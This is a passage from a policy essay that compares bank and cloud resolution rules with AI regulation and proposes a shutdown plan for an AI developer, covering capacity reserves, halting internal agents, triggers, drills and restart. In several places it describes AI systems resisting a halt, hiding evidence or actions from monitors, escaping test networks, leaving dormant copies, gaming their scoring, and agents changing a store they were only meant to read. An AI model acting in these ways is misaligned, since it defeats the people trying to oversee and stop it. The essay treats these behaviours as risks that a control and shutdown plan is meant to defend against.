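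Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer. The spending test also has a gap for a government concerned with dependence. A company that spends $200 million a year on a model that manages hospital records would be exempt, although halting it might do more harm than halting a much larger developer.

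The proposal's greatest weakness is that it specifies who should be regulated but not how. Both authors are unsure what the duties should be and may disagree about them. Their examples range from regular disclosure of new capabilities, through a chief risk officer and independent audits, to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power plants. Only the nuclear model, with its operating licences, comes close to a power to halt a developer, and none of the examples covers how a halt would affect customers.

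A legislature could fill that gap by requiring shutdown drills and plans from any developer that meets the spending test, whether or not it sells anything. The legislature would need a separate test, based on customers rather than spending, to identify the small company that hospital records depend on.

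## What the cases share, and a shutdown plan for an AI developer

The nine cases differ in how a company comes under the rules, who can act against it, what has to keep running and who bears the cost.

| Case | What earns a listing | Who can act | What must keep running | Who pays | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global bank list | A score of 130 for the damage a failure would do | National supervisors | Nothing specific | The bank's shareholders | Yes, every year since 2011 |
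| American non-bank designations | A vote that the firm could threaten financial stability | Financial Stability Oversight Council and Federal Reserve | Critical functions, through a living will | The company | Four firms, all released by 2018 |
| Living wills | Size | Federal Reserve and FDIC | Critical functions | The bank, then its shareholders and bondholders | Regulators have rejected plans; they had not used the takeover power by September 2024 |
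| Rescues of March 2023 | No listing needed | Swiss and American authorities | Deposits and payments | Shareholders, some bondholders and other banks, with state support | Yes |
| DORA | Four criteria, including substitutability | Overseers advise; a bank's own supervisor can make it leave | Banks' critical or important functions | Suppliers and banks | 19 suppliers on the first list |
| UK critical third parties | Treasury's opinion that disruption could threaten the financial system | Three financial regulators | The supplier's systemic services | Suppliers and banks | Nine suppliers by mid-November 2026 |
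| June 2026 order | No listing needed | US Commerce Department | Nothing | Anthropic and its customers | Yes, for almost three weeks |
| EU AI Act | A highly capable model | European Commission | Nothing | The developer | Requests for information, but no withdrawal |
| Proposals for AI developers | Dependent customers, research spending or a risk score | A new council or agency | Essential services, in one plan | Levies on the industry | No |

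The rules for banks and cloud companies protect services, but they were not written for a service that is itself dangerous. The June order and the AI Act address dangerous models but do not protect the customers who rely on them.

### What has to stop and what has to continue

A living will lets a bank's parent company fail while the payments business keeps running. This works because the payments business itself is sound.

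Cloud rules are meant to prevent interruptions, which helps customers but weakens their reason to keep a fallback. Suppose a bank pays $5 million a year for a fallback and loses $1 million for each hour without its AI supplier. With ten hours of outages a year, the fallback saves $10 million, so the bank keeps the fallback. If better oversight cuts the outages to one hour, the fallback saves only $1 million, so the bank drops it.

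The bank would keep the fallback if it also counted the chance of a government halt. A 1% yearly chance of a 30-day halt means an expected loss of 7.2 hours a year, or $7.2 million. But a bank that thinks no government would halt the supplier ignores this loss and drops the fallback, which makes a halt more damaging and the government less likely to order one. DORA's exit plans and contingency measures work against this cycle because the bank must have them however likely it thinks a halt is.

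A stop order has to end the dangerous activity while customers' work continues. If the danger is in the model customers use, another model or a person has to take over their work. The amount of work that has to move depends on where the danger lies.

| Where the danger lies | What the order ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| A model on sale | Every copy, including those at cloud companies | Older models and rivals' models |
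| A training run | The run and the experiments that feed it | Every model already on sale |
| Agents inside the company | All internal use of the model behind them | Every model on sale that does not share the flaw |

An order that halts only training or internal use need not take anything away from customers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) apply this idea worldwide in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for runs above 10²², and let people keep using current AI. Inspectors would track AI chips and check whether the chips were being used to train new models or run existing ones. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Inspectors could still make the same check at a single developer.

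Existing AI rules seldom distinguish between these cases. Perez compared forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover stopping a system while it is running. In the EU, the company that uses the system controls the stop button, and no public authority may press it. None of the forty specifies who may allow a stopped system to restart.

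### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Regulators close a bank on a Friday evening so that they have until Monday morning to arrange what comes next. AI services have no closing time, so if a payment system uses a model to check for fraud, the check fails at the first payment after the model is withdrawn.

Customers can address this by setting up the switch before any order arrives. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends circuit breakers for accidents involving AI systems. These are automatic measures that people install in advance and can quickly reset, like the rules that pause trading when share prices collapse. A bank could similarly program its payment system to call a rival developer's model whenever the usual one does not respond.

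People take longer to switch models than software does. Changing the model on one of the Pentagon's classified networks takes minutes, but retraining the staff who rely on it takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it disappeared, yet Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the loss as "deeply jarring" for its users. A shutdown plan can protect automated services within minutes, but office workers will work more slowly for weeks.

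Rival developers may also rent computers from the same cloud companies, so an outage could take down the substitute along with the original. In a halt, however, sharing a cloud may help, because the cloud company is still working and could rent the chips that ran the withdrawn model to a rival whose model already runs on that type of chip.

A flaw that several models share would be a more serious problem. Mehta lists the ways this could happen, including common training data, the same starting model and the same safety tests. Mehta also wants a regulator to watch for jailbreaks that work on two developers' systems. The regulator should run that check on any rival the plan relies on. If every rival had the flaw, customers would be left with older models, simpler software and their own staff.

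Banking also has a lender of last resort. The Swiss central bank could lend Credit Suisse CHF 168 billion within days because it can create Swiss francs, but nobody can create a trained model or a datacentre that quickly. The best substitute is to arrange replacement capacity beforehand, through contracts for rivals' computing power and an older model kept ready to run. Unlike central bank lending, this capacity is limited to what was set aside, but it can still be enough because only part of the lost work is urgent, whereas a bank in a run must pay every depositor who asks. Replacement capacity does nothing, however, about a dangerous system that has already spread.

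Any test of dependence would miss a project with few customers, such as a laboratory's private model or a secret government programme. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems. It would miss such projects too, because it covers only companies that offer their technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

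The remedy is to use a different test for each duty. Halting a project that has no customers harms hardly anyone outside it, so the project needs no plan for replacing its services. It needs only a way to stop its internal work, and a legislature could require that of every company that meets Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test. A government programme would still fall outside that test unless the law named it, and officials may not want it named.

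Governments are also customers of AI developers. *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that until early 2026 Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was already part of many military and national security platforms by the time President Trump gave the military six months to phase it out. A government that relies this heavily on a model might not order a halt, or might exempt itself. An exemption would be dangerous because the military's copy of a flawed model may have access to the most sensitive systems.

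Government departments should therefore have exit plans as banks do, and the official who orders a halt should not run a department that uses the model. A department that cannot switch in time could fall back on an older model instead of receiving an exemption. Perez also wants the supervising authority to be able to work without the AI systems it may order others to stop. These measures would not remove the conflict of interest, because a president could still overrule the official.

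A dangerous AI system may resist being halted, whereas Credit Suisse could only object in writing. If AI agents write the company's software, they may also have written the shutdown procedure. In its safety policy, which Perez quotes, Anthropic acknowledges that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind its risk assessments and be good at obscuring evidence.

People can reduce this risk by writing and checking the internal part of the plan themselves, on computers the agents cannot reach. The controls must also work without the model's cooperation. Some researchers propose AI chips that stop unless a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their permission to run. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests strict identity checks at cloud companies, online banks and job platforms, which would make it harder for an escaped system to earn money and rent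 computers.

This reply is the weakest because it works only if the system is still confined. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system could leave dormant copies on other devices and restart them once the emergency measures end. Stopping it might then require shutting down communication networks or even power supplies, which is far beyond any one company's plan.

### Who is served first

Researchers have begun to publish emergency plans for a loss of control over AI. Gruetzemacher surveys several, including two from the research institute RAND and one from Apollo Research. These plans concentrate on coordinating the response and containing the system. Gruetzemacher adds that officials are more likely to order drastic measures if they know that the resulting harm will be manageable. The same reasoning favours a plan for customers.

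The figures in this plan are invented. A developer serves 35% of a country's demand for AI models, measured by how much text the models process. Rivals could take on another 12% of the country's demand, partly by making their own least urgent customers wait. Critical uses among the developer's customers, such as screening payments and sorting emergency calls, need 8%. The government has to withdraw the developer's newest model, which is flawed, and halt the company's internal use at the same time.

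Rivals have spare capacity for only about a third of the lost work, but that is one and a half times what the critical uses need. The danger is that less critical customers will take it first. If rivals divided it evenly among all the customers who lost service, critical uses would get about 2.7% of national demand, when they need 8%. The plan therefore assigns this capacity in advance.

| Customers' work | Points | Where it goes | How fast |
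|---|---|---|---|
| Critical uses already tested on a rival's model | 6 | Rivals | 10 minutes |
| Critical uses tested only on this developer's models | 2 | An older model at another host | 1 hour |
| Work that becomes urgent within days, such as payroll | 6 | Rivals' remaining capacity | 3 days |
| Everything else | 21 | Customers' own fallbacks, or a waiting list | As capacity appears |

Under the table's figures, the 6 points of critical work would still fit if rivals could supply only half of what they promised. The waiting list would also shrink over time as rivals took over chips the developer had been using. If half of the developer's work ran at cloud companies, 17.5 points' worth of chips would become free. Rivals could take on nearly 6 more points if they could use a third of those chips within a week.

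Each customer needs to sort its work by what would happen without the model. Shelby divides uses of AI into those that can move to another model, those that can continue at a lower standard with staff or simple software, and those with no alternative. Some work in the second group does not need to move to a rival, because staff can do it. Critical uses with no alternative are the most worrying, and Shelby wants firms to redesign them so that they can move. In this plan, customers with such uses get the older model, which gives them time, but they still need to redesign.

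The developer cannot see its indirect customers, so a hospital that uses the model through a software supplier would have to register its critical use and give the supplier a priority code to send with each request. Customers would be tempted to exaggerate how much of their use is critical, and the plan would fail if they registered 20 points. Registration should therefore carry obligations, such as testing the switch regularly and contributing to the cost.

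### The older model and the reserve

Software buyers have long protected themselves with escrow, in which a neutral company keeps a copy of a program and releases it if the supplier fails. A stored copy is not enough for a large AI model, because a customer such as a hospital has neither the chips nor the engineers to run it. Under this plan, another company keeps the older model running at low volume and adds computing power when the order comes. That company needs its own trained staff, since the developer's engineers may be busy or under investigation.

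The bill in the U.S. Congress gives the idea some support. It would oblige the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider requiring developers to be able to move dependent work to a backup or an earlier version of the model. In June, Anthropic's older models kept running, but an order against the whole company could have removed them too.

Each extra copy of a model is another that someone could steal. The plan should therefore use a model that the public has used for some time and whose abilities open-weight models already match, so that a thief would gain little. The older model may share the newest one's flaw, particularly if the developer trained both similarly. In that case, staff and simple rules would have to handle the 2 points of critical work, even if rivals had spare capacity, because nobody would have tested the rivals' models for that work.

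Suppose the emergency service costs $20 million a day, including the rivals' extra computing, hosting for the older model, and support staff for customers who are switching. A 90-day reserve would then cost $1.8 billion, about 16 days' sales for a developer with annual sales of $40 billion. The reserve would last almost five times as long as the June order kept Fable 5 offline, but less than half the time the Pentagon expected to need to replace Claude. A six-month reserve, covering the period American regulators want banks' service companies to be able to fund, would cost about $3.6 billion.

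The developer should pay most of this in advance, because it may have little income during a halt. A separate trustee should hold the money so that neither the developer nor its creditors can use it for anything else. The money should pay for customers' replacement services, not the developer's lost profits. Covering lost profits would create moral hazard, because the developer would bear less of the cost of its own dangerous system. False alarms would also use up the reserve, at $200 million for a ten-day halt, and someone would have to refill it.

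Money in the reserve cannot create more chips, so the rivals must sign contracts in advance that promise capacity and specify which of their own customers will wait.

### Halting internal use at once

No outside customer uses the developer's internal agents, so the developer can halt them without waiting for replacements. Perez identifies six places where someone can interrupt a running agent and explains why none is enough alone.

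| Place to cut | What it stops | What can carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | New text and instructions | Instructions already issued | Developer |
| The agent's tools and services | Actions through those tools | Attempts through other tools | Company using the agent |
| The server running the agent's program | That copy of the program | A copy restarted elsewhere | Company using the agent, or its cloud supplier |
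| The servers running the model | Answers to requests | The program, with actions already under way | Developer |
| The processors | Computing on those chips | Copies on other chips | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Everything on that equipment | Effects already outside it | Utility or datacentre |

When a bank uses an agent, several companies control these places and have to act together. Inside a laboratory, the developer controls most of them, which makes a quick halt much easier. It could start by cutting the agents' network access and cancelling their passwords, which limits new damage and keeps the evidence. It could then stop the model's servers, the agents' programs and any related training. Training runs save their progress at intervals, so a halt loses only the work done since the last save. Cutting the power comes last because it can destroy records that investigators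 need.

The list of six places needs a seventh, shared stores of software components. In July, OpenAI's agents communicated through one that they were supposed to read but not change. A developer should include every such store in its plan and be able to lock it.

A halt cannot recall a message or undo a payment, so Perez proposes a delay between an agent's instruction and any irreversible effect. At an AI developer, for example, a transfer of model weights or a change to the public product could wait an hour for a person's approval. If a halt came during that hour, staff would cancel the instruction.

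The public service may depend on internal agents without anybody having noticed. Living wills made banks look for this kind of hidden dependency. Suppose agents repair 900 of the service's 1,000 weekly faults and engineers repair the other 100. Once the agents stop, the engineers have ten times as many faults to repair, and customers could lose models that the order never covered. The developer can reduce the number of faults by freezing all changes to its software, but it must also keep enough engineers who can run the service by hand.

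Developers have already interrupted their own internal work. In February 2026, Anthropic undid some of the training of Mythos Preview after finding that the model was gaming its scoring, and in April it froze some of its training environments. It disclosed both delays only in August. That month, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had dangerous hacking abilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test systems, but development continued. These cases suggest that internal halts are practical. Outsiders need a way to check them, however, because the companies chose what to stop and, in Anthropic's case, when to tell anyone.

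### The trigger and the person who gives the order

In February 2026 a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders walked past for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and the man later died. Perez tells the story because there was a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed, but nobody had the job of doing so.

The shutdown plan therefore makes specific people responsible for ordering a halt. At the developer, a duty officer can halt all internal use without asking the chief executive, and the company may not punish the officer for a false alarm. In government, the head of the AI supervisory authority can order a model off the market, and a deputy can do so when the head is unavailable. The following example, which again uses invented times, shows how a halt might go.

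| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2 p.m. | The developer detects internal agents outside their permitted network, and the duty officer halts all internal use |
| 2:15 p.m. | The developer and its cloud suppliers confirm what has stopped and report any copies they cannot find |
| 3 p.m. | The head of the authority receives the evidence, the list of critical uses and an estimate of the damage from a withdrawal |
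| By 2 a.m. Wednesday | The head orders the newest public model withdrawn, or records the reasons for leaving it on sale |
| Within 10 minutes of the order | Critical uses begin moving to rivals |
| Day 14 | The order ends unless the authority renews it with fresh reasons |
| Day 90 | The reserve runs out |

The duty officer acts on a simple sign because an unnecessary internal halt does the public almost no harm. The official has up to 12 hours because withdrawing a public model is more disruptive, and investigators need time to find out whether that model shares the flaw. If the public model is itself attacking people, the official should not wait.

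The U.S. Congress bill has a good list of triggers. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a halt after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Homeland Security Secretary could do so if unintended behaviour had killed ten people or done $100 million of damage, or if an AI system had interfered with a shutdown instruction or hidden its actions from monitors, even if no one had been harmed.

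The bill's main gap is that it covers these incidents only if they happen outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test, so a developer in the same position could argue that the power did not apply. The government could answer that a test is no longer structured once the agents have left it. A shutdown plan should settle this beforehand by counting any escape from a test as a trigger.

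The bill would give a developer 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the developer would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court. This process is close to the narrow, quick review that American law provides for bank takeovers.

Fines may not be enough to enforce the order. The bill caps fines for disobeying at $20 million a day, while a developer with $40 billion in annual sales takes in about $110 million a day. The government must also give notice and allow a hearing before it fines the developer. The Attorney General could ask a court for stronger measures, but that takes time. The authority should therefore also be able to order the developer's cloud suppliers to cut access, as Perez recommends.

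A shutdown order that several companies must obey is easier to fake. An attacker who could impersonate the authority could shut down a third of the country's AI service with one message. Each company should therefore verify the order through a channel that the AI system cannot use, and the system should play no part in deciding whether the order is valid.

### Drills

Published proposals for drills mostly describe tabletop exercises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends regular simulations for AI companies, computing suppliers and government agencies, so that staff remember what to do. Mehta proposes exercises in which one team attacks and another defends, for example in an attempt to smuggle a model out of a laboratory. Observers would record how quickly the defenders assessed the problem and how long the intruder kept access.

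Developers' promises have been vague. In an earlier version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to develop procedures for pausing training and to run exercises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company some credit but objected that this was a promise about the future, not a description of existing procedures.

Talking through a shutdown would not reveal an agent that nobody had listed, so the plan also requires live drills. Every three months, the developer halts all internal use without warning its staff. Suppose a drill stops 3,960 of 4,000 agents within 15 minutes, but network logs show the other 40 still working an hour later. Somebody had started them under an old account, which the developer can now close. Without the drill, it might have discovered the account only during an escape.

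Twice a year, the developer also withdraws its newest public model for an hour, and customers with critical uses have to switch. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, an hour's sales come to less than $5 million. The developer should tell customers the week of each drill but not the hour. A hospital should have staff standing by for the first few drills, because a failed switch could harm patients.

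The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could watch these drills. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed giving such evaluators the same access as employees and a right to publish. The arrangement is voluntary, so it would take a law to guarantee their access if a developer changed its mind.

The drills must test all the steps together. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) examines what governments would need to be able to do in different AI emergencies. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities it rates have no substitute, so a single gap could ruin the response. If each of the 12 worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only 54% of the time. At 99% each, the figure would be 89%.

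These ratings are preliminary because the researchers rated only 13 of the 65 abilities they identified, and no more than two people rated each one. They also found that existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber emergency without special preparation, but were much less ready for a loss of control. That is plausible, since governments have dealt with epidemics and hackers for decades but have never had to regain control of an AI system.

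### Starting again

Perez argues that each order should specify what has to happen before the system can return and who may certify that it has happened. The June order did not specify the conditions for return. The certifier should not be the duty officer or anyone else at the developer.

Restarting too early could undo the halt. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a system from removing the threat, because a system that is only contained can resume what it was doing when the barriers come down. Before any restart under this plan, the developer must account for every copy and explain how the agents got out. Outside evaluators must then try to repeat the escape against the repaired controls.

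The developer would bring its models back in stages, starting with internal agents on a closed network, where they could not change the public product. Selected customers would then get the repaired public model, as approved organisations got Mythos 5 back before Fable 5 returned. Critical uses should come back last, after the model has run for several weeks without trouble, because they already have a working substitute and would suffer most from a second halt. Customers who prefer their new supplier should be free to stay with it.
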